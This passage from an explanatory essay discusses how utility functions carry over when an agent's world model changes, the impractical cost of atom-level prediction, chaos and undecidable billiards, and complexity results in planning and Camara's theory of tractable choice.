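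| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The translation works well there because the ends look different from everywhere else. A move right from new position 4 translates perfectly, since φ maps new position 4 to old position 3, the move leads to old position 4, and ψ maps that to new position 5. The translation fits poorly in the middle, where a move right from new position 2 should lead to new position 3, but the roundabout prediction gives this a probability of only 0.28, for a score of about 1.26.

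With the other goal, the translation gives new position 3 half the utility of new position 4. Whether this is right depends on why the agent wanted to stand there. If it wanted to be one step from the right-hand wall, new position 3 should be worth nothing. The old utility function doesn't record the reason, so no translation can recover it.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is intractable for large models. Translating between a model with a thousand states and one with a million would require a billion probabilities for φ alone. The method also relies entirely on how states behave and what the agent observes in them. If the grandmother's cup and its replica behave and look alike, the method cannot determine which new state corresponds to which cup, although only one of them matters to the woman.

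Wentworth calls a related difficulty the pointers problem. People's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, a woman may care which of two identical cups belonged to her grandmother. A robot may have a more accurate model that contains no such variable, so it is unclear what the robot should do to give her what she wants. Jeffrey's theory doesn't remove this problem, because it attaches her desirabilities to her propositions and doesn't explain how to find the corresponding propositions in the robot's model. A solution would be easier if accurate models of the same world tended to contain the same variables, and Wentworth investigates whether they do in later work on "natural latents".

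### Thinking of something new

Sometimes an agent keeps her old concepts and thinks of a possibility she had overlooked. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't handle this, because her probabilities for the old possibilities already add up to 1. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities and that her attitude to risk should stay the same.

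Suppose she thinks the cup will stay intact with probability 0.9 and break with probability 0.1, and then realises that she might slip on a wet floor. If she gives slipping a probability of 0.1, the others become 0.81 and 0.09, still in a ratio of nine to one. The rule does not determine how likely or how bad slipping is. According to the encyclopedia, the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest that people can judge both from how often, and how badly, they were surprised in the past. This would give the person at the table some basis for the number she needed when she added "something else happens" to her small world.

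Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject the rule because a new possibility can also change how likely the old ones seem. Suppose it occurs to her for the first time that a loose tablecloth might catch on her sleeve. She thinks there is an even chance that the cloth is loose, and she gives the cup a 0.3 probability of breaking if the cloth is loose and 0.1 if it isn't. The probability of breaking is now 0.2, and the ratio has fallen from 9:1 to 4:1. A defender of the rule can reply that she first becomes aware of tablecloths, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and then considers what she knows about them, which changes it. But it is doubtful that people ever go through the first step separately, and the rule gives them little guidance if the second step can change any ratio.

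A discovery can also eliminate old possibilities, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory to allow this. She may find out that the "cup" is a very good painting on the tabletop, so it could never have broken. Even then, she keeps her old concept of a cup and has only learned that there isn't one on the table.

In *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (2025), Ngo objects that expected-utility theory treats beliefs and goals as separate, although agents express both in the same concepts. When those concepts change, beliefs and goals change together. Jeffrey's theory partly answers the objection, since it gives each proposition both a probability and a desirability, but it starts from a fixed set of propositions.

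For example, the owner of the chipped cup may learn to tell harmless chips from cracks that will split the cup when she pours in hot tea. The distinction changes her predictions, because cracked cups break more often, and her desires, because she would rather throw a cracked cup away. Suppose "chipped" had a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 1, and she now divides it into harmless chips, with probability 0.06 and desirability 5, and cracks, with probability 0.04. The old desirability stands only if cracks have a desirability of −5, since (0.06·5 + 0.04·(−5))/0.1 = 1. But if she thinks about scalding tea and decides that a crack is worth −20, the average for "chipped" falls to −5. Her numbers then conflict under the averaging rule, but the rule doesn't determine whether she was wrong about chipped cups before or is exaggerating the danger of cracks now.

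## How much computation an atomic-level state would take

An ordinary ceramic cup weighs about 300 grams. Ceramics vary, but silica, which has two oxygen atoms for every silicon atom, is close enough for a rough count. One mole of silica weighs 60 grams, so the cup contains 5 moles, with three atoms per unit:

5 × 3 × 6×10²³ ≈ 9×10²⁴ atoms

In classical physics, the state of an atom consists of three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. At 8 bytes per number, the cup takes about 4×10²⁶ bytes. The market research firm IDC forecast in *Installed Base of Storage Capacity More Than Doubling by 2023* (2019) that all the world's storage devices together would hold 11.7 zettabytes, or about 10²² bytes, in 2023. The cup needs some 37,000 times as much, so that storage could hold the state of a ceramic fragment weighing 8 milligrams. Capacity has grown since then, but IDC's *Worldwide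 Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) describes its expansion as "defined by uncertainty and restraint". Even a memory that stored one bit in each atom would need 384 atoms for every atom of the cup, and would weigh 115 kilograms if it were made of silica.

### One second of motion

At each time step, a program that simulates atoms calculates the force on each one, uses the force to update its velocity, and uses the velocity to update its position. The steps have to be much shorter than the atoms' fastest vibrations, which in silica take a few tens of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). With steps of one femtosecond, one second of the cup's motion takes 10¹⁵ steps and about 10⁴⁰ atom updates. A computer that made 10¹⁸ updates a second would need 3×10¹⁴ years, about 20,000 times the age of the universe.

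No existing machine comes close to that speed on realistic materials. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics*, report about 7×10¹⁰ atom updates a second for water, using all of LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen. At that rate, simulating one second of the cup would take 4×10²¹ years.

Adding more computers helps only up to a point, because they can divide the atoms among themselves but each step needs the result of the one before. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) tests a widely used simulation program on several of the largest supercomputers. With two of its models of atomic forces, the program reaches about 1,000 steps a second for any number of atoms, provided there are enough processors. Even with unlimited hardware of this kind, simulating one second of the cup's motion would take about 30,000 years. Simulating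 the cup breaking requires a model in which chemical bonds can form and break. With ReaxFF, a model of this type, none of the machines exceeds 100 steps a second, so one second of motion would take at least 300,000 years.

By contrast, a rigid-body model of the cup needs only 12 numbers, three each for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. They fit in 96 bytes, and a phone can update them far faster than real time. But the model can't represent the cup chipping or breaking.

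### The largest simulations

Simulations have grown quickly. Chen and colleagues compare theirs with earlier ones that also use machine learning to approximate the forces found in quantum calculations:

| Year | Material | Atoms | Machine | Atoms in the cup for each atom simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Water | 679 million | Summit | 1.3×10¹⁶ |
| 2022 | Water | 3.9 billion | Summit | 2.3×10¹⁵ |
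| 2025 | Lead titanate | 1.23 trillion | Aurora | 7.3×10¹² |
| 2026 | Iron germanium | 1.34 trillion | LineShine | 6.7×10¹² |

The iron germanium in the last row is a block about 3 micrometres long, too small to see. Chen and colleagues don't say how much time they simulated in total, but at the speed they report, each step of the full block takes about 24 seconds. Simulating a nanosecond in one-femtosecond steps would take the whole machine nine months.

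*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) reports a much larger number of atoms, in a simulation of the steel in a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel. The simulation has 708,600 blocks of 2 trillion atoms each, or 1.4×10¹⁸ atoms. That is only about 0.13 milligrams of steel, so the blocks can only be samples of a vessel metres across. The simulation is also meant to cover years. A year contains 3×10¹⁹ picoseconds, or 3×10²² femtoseconds, so no method that followed every vibration could simulate that much time.

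Biologists have simulated longer periods by not representing individual atoms. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a genome cut down to little more than it needs to live. The model follows the cell's essential molecules through 105 minutes of growth and division, according to *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, from the Science and Technology Center for Quantitative Cell Biology. Particle.news' *Researchers Deliver 4D Whole-Cell Simulation That Replicates Minimal Bacterium's Full Life Cycle* reports that the simulation took six days on two graphics processors, and that the simulated cells divided, on average, within about two minutes of the time real ones take. At 1,000 steps a second, with each step covering one femtosecond, an atomic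 simulation of the same 105 minutes would take about 200 million years.

ScienceBlog reports that the molecular model leaves out the clusters of ribosomes that read one genetic message together, so it makes slightly too little of some large proteins. It also pushes the two daughter chromosomes apart with an artificial force, because nobody knows how this bacterium separates them. An atomic simulation wouldn't need the mechanism as an input, which is an advantage of working at the lowest level, but nobody can run one long enough to see a cell divide.

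### Unaffordable but tractable

Simulating the cup takes an enormous amount of computation, but it isn't intractable in the technical sense, because the work grows only polynomially with the number of atoms. Most forces between atoms fade quickly with distance, so a program can ignore all but an atom's near neighbours, about 110 of them in the iron germanium. Doubling the number of atoms then doubles the work. Chen and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of LineShine nodes from one to 20,480 while keeping the number of atoms per node the same, and the time per step rose by only about 17%. Electrical forces in silica reach further, but standard methods can calculate them with work that grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms. Even a crude program that compared every pair of atoms, making about 4×10⁴⁹ comparisons per step, would do work that grows with the square of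 the number of atoms, which is still polynomial.

Uncertainty about the starting state need not make the growth exponential either, because an agent doesn't have to list a probability for every possible arrangement of atoms. To estimate how likely she is to break the cup by reaching across it, she could draw 1,000 starting arrangements at random from those she considers possible, simulate each, and count the breakages. If the true probability is 0.1, her estimate will typically be off by about 0.01, however many atoms there are. This multiplies the computation for each action she considers by 1,000, which is small compared with 10⁴⁰. Finding a good sequence of actions is a separate problem, and can be intractable even when there are few objects.

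The case against predicting a cup atom by atom is strong because the numbers are so large that an improvement of a million or a billion times would make no practical difference. But showing that the calculation is intractable in the same sense as planning problems would take a different argument.

### Quantum states

Quantum mechanics seems to make an exact atomic-level state too large to store. Suppose each particle has two possible states, "up" and "down". The joint quantum state of several particles includes a number, called an amplitude, for every combination of ups and downs. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability of finding that combination. Two particles need four amplitudes, three need eight, and 300 need 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

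The largest complete calculation of this kind covers 50 particles. In *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025) simulated a quantum computer with 50 qubits (two-state units) on 16,384 chips of the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. At 16 bytes per amplitude, N qubits need 2^(N+4) bytes, or about 1.8×10¹⁶ bytes for 50 qubits. JUPITER had too little memory for that, so they stored each amplitude in 2 bytes, which generally loses some precision. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) reports that one JUPITER chip can handle 34 qubits, while 48 qubits take 16,384 chips. All the storage in IDC's forecast for 2023 would be enough for 69 qubits.

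This exponential growth comes from writing out every amplitude, which many calculations avoid. A classical computer can work out what a quantum computer would do by adding up contributions one at a time instead of storing them all. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) point out in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* that this takes only quadratically more memory than the quantum computer uses, although the known methods can take exponentially long.

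Other methods also save time by exploiting the structure of particular states. De Raedt and colleagues describe tensor networks, which store a state compactly when its particles are only weakly entangled, roughly meaning that each can nearly be described without the others. Chemists often use density functional theory, which replaces the joint state of all the electrons with their density at each point in space. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, apply a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. These methods are approximations or work only for some states, so they don't remove the exponential growth in computation in general.

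The exact quantum state hardly matters for the motion of a cup. In *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics* (2001), the physicist Michael Berry explains why, using Saturn's moon Hyperion as an example. If Hyperion were completely isolated, quantum effects would visibly change its rotation within about 37 years. But sunlight constantly falls on it. One photon has far too little energy to alter Hyperion's rotation, yet it disturbs the moon's quantum state enough to destroy the interference that the effects depend on. The light in a room does the same to a cup on a table. The cup's exact quantum state would have to include that light, but because of the light, ordinary mechanics describes the cup's motion very well.

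### Sensitivity to tiny disturbances

Even with enough computing power, an agent would need accurate starting data. In a chaotic system, nearly identical starting states diverge exponentially. Hyperion tumbles chaotically, and by Berry's figures any error in its measured rotation grows about 2.7-fold every 100 days. Measuring the rotation ten times more precisely would therefore extend a forecast by only about 230 days.

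Air is far more sensitive. In an estimate often credited to Berry, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe would completely change the paths of air molecules. This happens after about 60 collisions, or less than ten nanoseconds, according to notes on chaos by the physicist Hammett, which take the calculation from a textbook exercise.

Small errors grow quickly because an air molecule travels roughly 200 times its own width between collisions. If it arrives slightly off to one side, it bounces away at a slightly different angle, and by the next collision the error is about 200 times larger. After 60 collisions the error has grown by a factor of 200⁶⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, so even a minute disturbance is enough to change the molecule's path completely. An 8-byte number holds about 16 decimal digits, so a position stored in one loses all its accuracy after about seven collisions.

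Chaos doesn't make the calculation intractable, since each collision adds only two or three digits to the precision needed in the starting state, but nobody could measure those digits. They may not exist, because the estimate treats molecules as hard balls with exact positions and velocities, and real molecules have neither. According to Nautilus' *Why Every Coin Flip May Be a Schrödinger's Cat*, quantum uncertainty dominates after a single collision between molecules in air or water, and after eight between billiard balls. In billiards, the gravity of the people standing round the table can decide where a ball goes even sooner, after six or seven collisions, according to Gizmodo's *The Physical Limit of Trick Shots in Billiards*.

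An agent therefore can't predict the atomic-level state of a room even a microsecond ahead, but she may still be able to predict what happens to the cup. Hammett adds that butterflies can't make it snow in New York in July, however hard they flap their wings. Chaos in the air doesn't move a resting cup, although it may affect exactly where a crack runs if the cup falls. This unpredictability would be a serious problem for anyone whose utility function depended on the position of every atom, but it might not be for someone who cares only whether the cup breaks.

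### Motion that no algorithm can predict

Some idealised systems are unpredictable in principle even when their starting state is known exactly. From 1990 onwards, the physicist Cristopher Moore published simple equations of motion whose solutions carry out the steps of a universal computer, as Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) recount in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*. It is undecidable whether a program will ever stop, so it is also undecidable whether a path in such a system will ever reach the region that represents stopping.

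Moore suspected that a single particle bouncing around a flat table was too simple for this. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, prove that it is not. They begin with a Turing machine, a basic model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. Their billiard table imitates it as follows:

1. The particle's position across a corridor encodes the tape. The symbols become digits in base three, with 2 standing for 1. The tape 1, 0, 1, followed only by 0s, gives 0.202 in base three, or about 0.741. (The digits alternate between cells to the right and left of the starting point.)
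2. A smaller copy of this scale for each position of the head records where the head is. With the head at its starting cell, 0.741 becomes 0.580.
3. Curved walls move the head. To move it one cell to the right from there, they send a particle at x to x/3 + 2/3, which takes 0.580 to 0.860.
4. Short slanted pieces of wall read the symbol under the head, by reflecting the particle to the left for a 0 and to the right for a 1. A small change in their slope writes a new symbol.

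If the program stops, the particle hits a certain wall head-on and retraces its path forever; otherwise, the path never repeats. So no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the path is periodic.

The table needs walls with finer detail than any material could provide. If the corridor is a metre wide, each slanted piece is 11 centimetres wide when the head is at its starting cell. Once the head has moved six cells to the right, the pieces are about as wide as an atom, and after ten cells they are narrower than a proton. The particle must also be a point that never loses energy. The question must be about an unlimited future, because anyone can work out the path up to a fixed time by following it.

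Miranda and Ramos argue that the result bears on real physics because the motion of a gas of hard spheres is mathematically a kind of billiards in many dimensions. But the spheres determine the shape of the billiard table, and nobody has shown that this table has walls like the ones in the proof. Motion with soft walls also approaches billiards as the walls harden, but the two are known to agree only over finite times, and the undecidable questions have no time limit.

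Results about fluids rely on other idealisations, so they do not directly apply to the tea in the cup. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, found undecidable particle paths in a fluid without viscosity in a curved three-dimensional space. A version for ordinary space requires infinite energy, which *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) acknowledges is not physical. *From Navier-Stokes millennium-prize problem to soft matter computing* (2022) explains that, with viscosity, the fluid in the curved-space construction can carry out only a finite number of steps. Dyhr and colleagues have since found viscous flows that can compute for ever, but only by altering the geometry of the curved spaces that contain them.

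A little noise is enough to remove this sort of undecidability from bounded systems. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) proves that if a system receives a small random nudge at every step, then for almost every size of nudge, however small, an algorithm can compute how often the system will visit each region in the long run. Noise makes a single path harder to predict, but it also wipes out the fine detail that stored the tape. If nudges the width of an atom disturb a particle's position along a metre, the position has about 10¹⁰ distinguishable values and can store only about 33 bits, while a universal computer needs unlimited memory.

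Real cups are bounded, and the air and light around them are noisy, so there is no reason to think that their motion is undecidable. Predicting the world around them can still be intractable, because some objects have a lot of reliable memory. Suppose there is a laptop next to the cup. It is decidable whether the laptop's program will ever stop, since a machine with M bits of memory must stop or repeat a state within 2^M steps, but the general problem of predicting such machines is PSPACE-complete. A person reaching for the salt doesn't need to solve that problem unless what she wants depends on the laptop's distant future.

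## How hard it is to choose when the objects are already given

An agent doesn't have to compute this physics if its designer gives it coarse states to start with. Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe a kitchen, such as "the cup is on the table" and "the kettle is full". They combine into 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible outcomes. As with Schwarz's robot and its 50 propositions, if the values of the facts can be added together, the agent needs only 30 numbers instead of a separate utility for each outcome. It can also give each pair of facts a bonus or penalty, such as a bonus for hot tea in a clean cup, which brings the total to 30 + 435 = 465 numbers.

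A short utility function doesn't make choosing easy. The agent still has to work out which of the billion outcomes it can reach, how likely they are, and which actions lead to the best ones.

### Planning, predicting and moving

The table lists six results on how this work grows with the number of facts, steps, joints or blocks. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. For the other problems in the table, this is widely believed but not proved.

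| Problem | What the agent has | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS planning | The facts true at the start, each action's preconditions and effects, and a goal | Does any sequence of actions reach the goal? | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning under partial observation | A full list of states, with probabilities, costs and observations, and a number of steps no larger than the number of states | Can any policy keep the expected cost within a given limit? | PSPACE-complete |
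| Compactly described MDP | Yes-or-no facts, a goal, and short rules for how each action changes the facts' probabilities | Does any policy reach the goal with at least a given probability? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Probabilistic inference | A Bayesian network, which specifies how the probability of each fact depends on a few others | Does a given fact have a probability above zero? | NP-hard |
| Moving a jointed body | Rigid parts linked by joints, fixed obstacles, and start and end positions | Can the body get from start to end without a collision? | PSPACE-hard |
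| Sliding blocks | Rectangular blocks in a box | Can a particular block reach a particular place? | PSPACE-complete |

In STRIPS, the classical planning language, actions add and delete facts. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. One difficulty is that the shortest plan can be extremely long. Suppose 30 lamps in a row are off and the goal is to have them all on. The agent can switch a lamp on only if every lamp to its right is on, and doing so switches all of those off. Each step then adds one to the binary number the lamps represent, so getting all 30 on takes 2³⁰ − 1 steps. At a million steps a second this takes about 18 minutes, but with 60 lamps it takes about 36,500 years.

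Partial observation makes planning hard even when there are few states, as Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987. They also found that the problem is only NP-complete if the agent observes nothing. Such an agent needs a single sequence of actions, while an agent that receives one of two signals at each step needs a plan for every sequence of signals, and there are about a million of those after 20 steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if the number of steps is unlimited, it is undecidable whether any plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

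In 1997, Michael Littman proved the EXPTIME result for compactly described MDPs. The agent in these problems sees the full state, but a few dozen facts can describe billions of possible states, and a good policy may need to choose different actions in many of them.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Three years later, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that approximation doesn't help in the worst case. Estimating the probability of a fact, given some evidence, is NP-hard for any guaranteed error below 1/2, and always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 1/2. Random sampling, such as estimating the chance of breaking a cup from 1,000 simulated reaches, works well for predictions from a known starting point. It can fail when the agent has observed something unlikely, because the agent has to discard every sample that disagrees with the observation.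 If the observation had a one-in-a-billion chance, the agent keeps only about one sample in a billion.

John Reif's 1979 result on jointed bodies matters less for someone reaching for the salt, because the difficulty grows with the number of joints, and a human arm has only about seven independent ways to bend or turn between shoulder and wrist. Jacob Schwartz and Micha Sharir showed in 1983 that the problem takes only polynomial time when that number is fixed. The sliding-block result, which Robert Hearn and Erik Demaine proved in the early 2000s, is more relevant to everyday tasks because the difficulty grows with the number of objects. Getting a jar from the back of a packed cupboard is a problem of this kind, though usually an easy one.

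### Pleasing an unknown visitor

Complexity theorists usually prove that a problem is hard by translating a known hard problem into it, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one. *Computationally Tractable Choice*, by the economist Modibo Camara (2021), does this for expected utility itself. A story about a host illustrates the simplest case.

The host expects one visitor, who is equally likely to be any of m people. Before the visit, she must make n decisions with two options each, such as tea or coffee and cups or mugs. Each possible visitor has two wishes and will be happy if at least one is met. The host's utility is 1 if the visitor is happy and 0 if not, so her expected utility is the share of the m people her choices would make happy.

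Suppose a host must choose between tea and coffee, and between cups and mugs, before one of four equally likely visitors arrives. The first is happy with either tea or cups, the second with either tea or mugs, the third with either coffee or cups, and the fourth with either coffee or mugs. Every combination disappoints exactly one of them, so if pleasing the visitor is worth 1 and disappointing them 0, the host's expected utility is 0.75. In general, finding the choices that please the most people is a problem called MAX 2-SAT, which computer scientists have known to be NP-hard since 1976, although finding out whether the host can please everybody can be done in polynomial time. A method that always maximised her expected utility in polynomial time would therefore solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time too.

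Each decision is simple, and so are the probabilities, but choosing is hard because the decisions interact. A visitor who is already happy with tea gains nothing from cups. Let xᵢ be 1 if decision i grants one of the visitor's wishes and 0 otherwise. The host's utility is then the largest of x₁, …, xₙ. If it were their sum, a second granted wish would count as much as the first, and she could make each decision separately, for example by counting the wishes for tea and for coffee and choosing the more popular drink.

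### Tractable choice as bracketing

Camara proves that something similar happens with almost every utility function. An outcome in the model is a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, such as the income from each of n investments. For each decision the agent has a short menu of gambles, and she can combine her choices from different menus in any way. With k options per decision, the menus take up space roughly proportional to n·k, but there are kⁿ combinations. The first theorem makes three assumptions:

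- Rationality: her choices maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require.
- Tractability: some algorithm makes the same choices as she does, in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menus.
- Symmetry: she doesn't care which entry of the list a number is in. A pound from one investment is as good as a pound from another.

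If P ≠ NP, her utility function must then have the form

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

and she chooses exactly like somebody who makes each decision without thinking about the others. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing. In the other direction, choosing from such menus is tractable for any utility function of this form whose values are easy to compute.

An investor who cares only about her total income has the utility function f(x₁ + … + xₙ). This is a sum of separate terms only if f is a straight line, which means she is indifferent to risk. Economists commonly assume that people dislike risk and use functions such as the square root, but nobody with such a function could maximise expected utility across all these menus in polynomial time.

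The theorem also weakens the defence that a rational agent only needs to choose *as if* she maximised expected utility, because it applies to her choices however she makes them. Camara points out that if habit or instinct led someone to choose correctly from every menu, other people could use her choices to solve famous hard problems.

Without symmetry the agent has slightly more freedom. In one of Camara's examples, a consumer decides where to live and what to buy, and the value of snow boots or a swimsuit depends on the city. Five cities and 20 products give 5·2²⁰ combinations, or about 5.2 million. But if each product's value depends on the city and not on the other products, she can decide on each product separately for each city, which takes 200 evaluations, and then compare the five results. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing.

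Camara proves that choice is tractable, possibly with the help of a short hint that depends only on the length of the menus, if the Hadwiger number of a certain graph grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The graph has a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that the utility function cannot separate. Its Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots that can remain after deleting dots and merging joined ones until every remaining pair is joined.

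Camara also proved the converse, that choice is intractable if the number grows any faster, but the proof relied on a version of the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, needs at least 2^(cn) time for n yes-or-no variables and some constant c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation a month later. Camara's version allows the algorithm a hint, so a fast algorithm that needs no hint refutes it too.

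The converse may still be true, but it no longer has a proof. A weaker version still holds if NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even with hints. Choice is then intractable whenever the Hadwiger number grows as fast as some power of n, such as √n. The theorem about symmetric utilities assumes only P ≠ NP, so the refutation doesn't affect it.

3-SAT has not become easier in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer.

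### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent whose real objective is intractable could still satisfy the axioms by maximising the expected value of a simpler utility function. Camara shows that by doing so she can lose almost all the value she could have achieved, as measured by her real objective.

Suppose a shop will draw one of 100 numbered balls, and a customer has 98 free tickets to fill in. On ticket n she can write either the number n or the pair 99 and 100. Each winning ticket wins her one cup, and x cups are worth √x to her. If she brackets narrowly, considering each ticket separately, she writes the pair on every ticket because it is twice as likely to win as the single number. She then has a 2% chance of winning 98 cups, which is worth 0.02·√98, or about 0.2. Writing the pair on one ticket and single numbers on the other 97 gives her a 99% chance of one cup, which is worth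 0.99. With 10,000 balls and 9,998 tickets, bracketing narrowly gets her only about 2% of the best possible value.

Camara proves that, for objectives like this one, every tractable way of choosing that obeys the axioms guarantees only a fraction of the best value, and that this fraction falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. The proof assumes that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm even with hints. Camara's outline also cites the converse that no longer has a proof, but the weaker version can replace it there.

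A simple greedy method does much better. The customer fills in the tickets in order, considering only those she has already completed. She writes the pair on ticket 1, because a 2% chance of a cup is better than a 1% chance. On ticket 2 the pair would add only 0.02·(√2 − 1), or about 0.008, while the number 2 adds 0.01, so she writes the number. She does the same on every later ticket and ends up with the full 0.99. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best possible value if more of anything never makes the agent worse off and every gain is worth less the more she already has. But no continuous utility function fits the method's choices, so an observer who relied on the axioms would call her irrational.

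"Half of the best value" only has meaning relative to a zero point, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale has no natural one. Camara measures from the outcome in which the agent receives nothing, and a different baseline would change the fractions. Another of Camara's results doesn't depend on the baseline. An agent can compute both the greedy choice and the choice given by a tractable, axiom-obeying method, then take whichever has the higher expected value. She then never does worse than the axiom-obeying method. This is a strong argument against treating the axioms as requirements for an agent with limited time, though it doesn't change which choice is best in any one case.

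*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classifies 68–78% of the subjects in its experiments as narrow bracketers and only 6–13% as taking all their decisions together. But laboratory tasks usually involve so few decisions that people could compare every combination, so intractability can't be the direct reason they bracket narrowly there. They may, however, be applying a habit that serves them well in larger problems.

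### Computing a utility function from preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a utility function exists, but doesn't provide a program for computing it. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, shows that an agent has a computable utility function if her preferences meet the usual axioms and are themselves computable. This means that for any simple gamble, one program lists everything she strictly prefers to it, and another lists everything she likes strictly less. The result holds even if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, such as every amount of money.

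The traveller choosing among Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam illustrates the computation. Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0, as before, so a gamble with a 0.7 chance of Cardiff and a 0.3 chance of Amsterdam has a utility of 0.7. Once Bangkok appears on the list of things she prefers to that gamble, Bangkok's utility must be above 0.7. Once it appears on the list of things she likes less than a gamble with a 0.8 chance of Cardiff and a 0.2 chance of Amsterdam, its utility must be below 0.8. The program can keep narrowing this range without confirming that she is exactly indifferent at 0.75, which the lists might never establish because they contain only strict preferences.

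Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If the outcomes form a suitably compact set, a computable utility function produces preferences that meet all the conditions. Whether this holds without compactness is an open question. Lopez-Wild's companion paper, *Computable Qualitative Probability*, applies the same approach to beliefs, starting from judgments about which events are more likely than others.

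Lopez-Wild presents computability as a middle ground between ideal and realistic agents, and leaves efficiency to later work. Camara addresses efficiency by showing that if an agent's choices are rational and tractable, an algorithm can quickly compute her utility function by offering her gambles like the traveller's. Anyone with a calculator can find the value of 50 cups to the customer with the tickets, and the host can easily check whether one visitor would be happy. But a utility function that is easy to compute can still be intractable to maximise, so computability leaves out most of what makes choosing hard.

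### Worst cases and ordinary kitchens

All these results concern worst cases, such as a kitchen whose lamps count in binary. On more ordinary problems, practical planners often find plans with hundreds of actions. One of the most influential planners, Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel's FF (2001), estimates how far a state is from the goal by assuming that actions never make a fact false. Under this assumption, a cup that a robot picks up is both in its hand and still on the table. The estimate is crude but fast, because finding a plan takes only polynomial time when actions require some facts to be true and never make any fact false, as Bylander had shown.

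Settling for a nearly optimal plan can also remove the difficulty. In the blocks world, a standard test problem, a robot rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the robot can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan has to move it at least once, so the result is at most twice as long as the shortest plan. The method works because finding some plan is easy in the blocks world. In STRIPS planning in general, even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

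Camara answers the worst-case objection in *Tractable Choice*. If a method takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest, a sensible agent stops after a minute and, if she has no answer, picks something reasonable. Her method is now tractable, but it isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that people who dislike worst cases should object to the definition of rationality instead of the definition of tractability. This seems right, and it means the objection supports a weaker kind of expected-utility reasoning, in which the agent usually chooses well.

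Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman reply differently in a 2011 paper that Camara discusses. They consider shoppers with fixed budgets and no uncertainty. If any utility function fits a finite record of purchases, so does one that is tractable to maximise. An economist with only such a record therefore never has to assume that the shopper solved an intractable problem.

*Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reports that people's performance and effort appear to match what complexity theory predicts about which instances of a problem are difficult. But people don't appear to set aside more effort in advance for a hard choice. An agent that planned to think longer about difficult problems would first have to recognise them.

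### When the agent can list its states

Some of these problems become easy if the description is long enough. When an agent can list every state of an MDP and always sees which one it is in, it can find the best policy with linear programming, a method for minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to inequalities. Let V(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ as before. The best values are the smallest numbers for which

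V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

for every state s and action a, where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. For example, if each step with an intact cup earns 1, and wiping the table breaks a cup near the edge with probability 0.2, then one of the inequalities is

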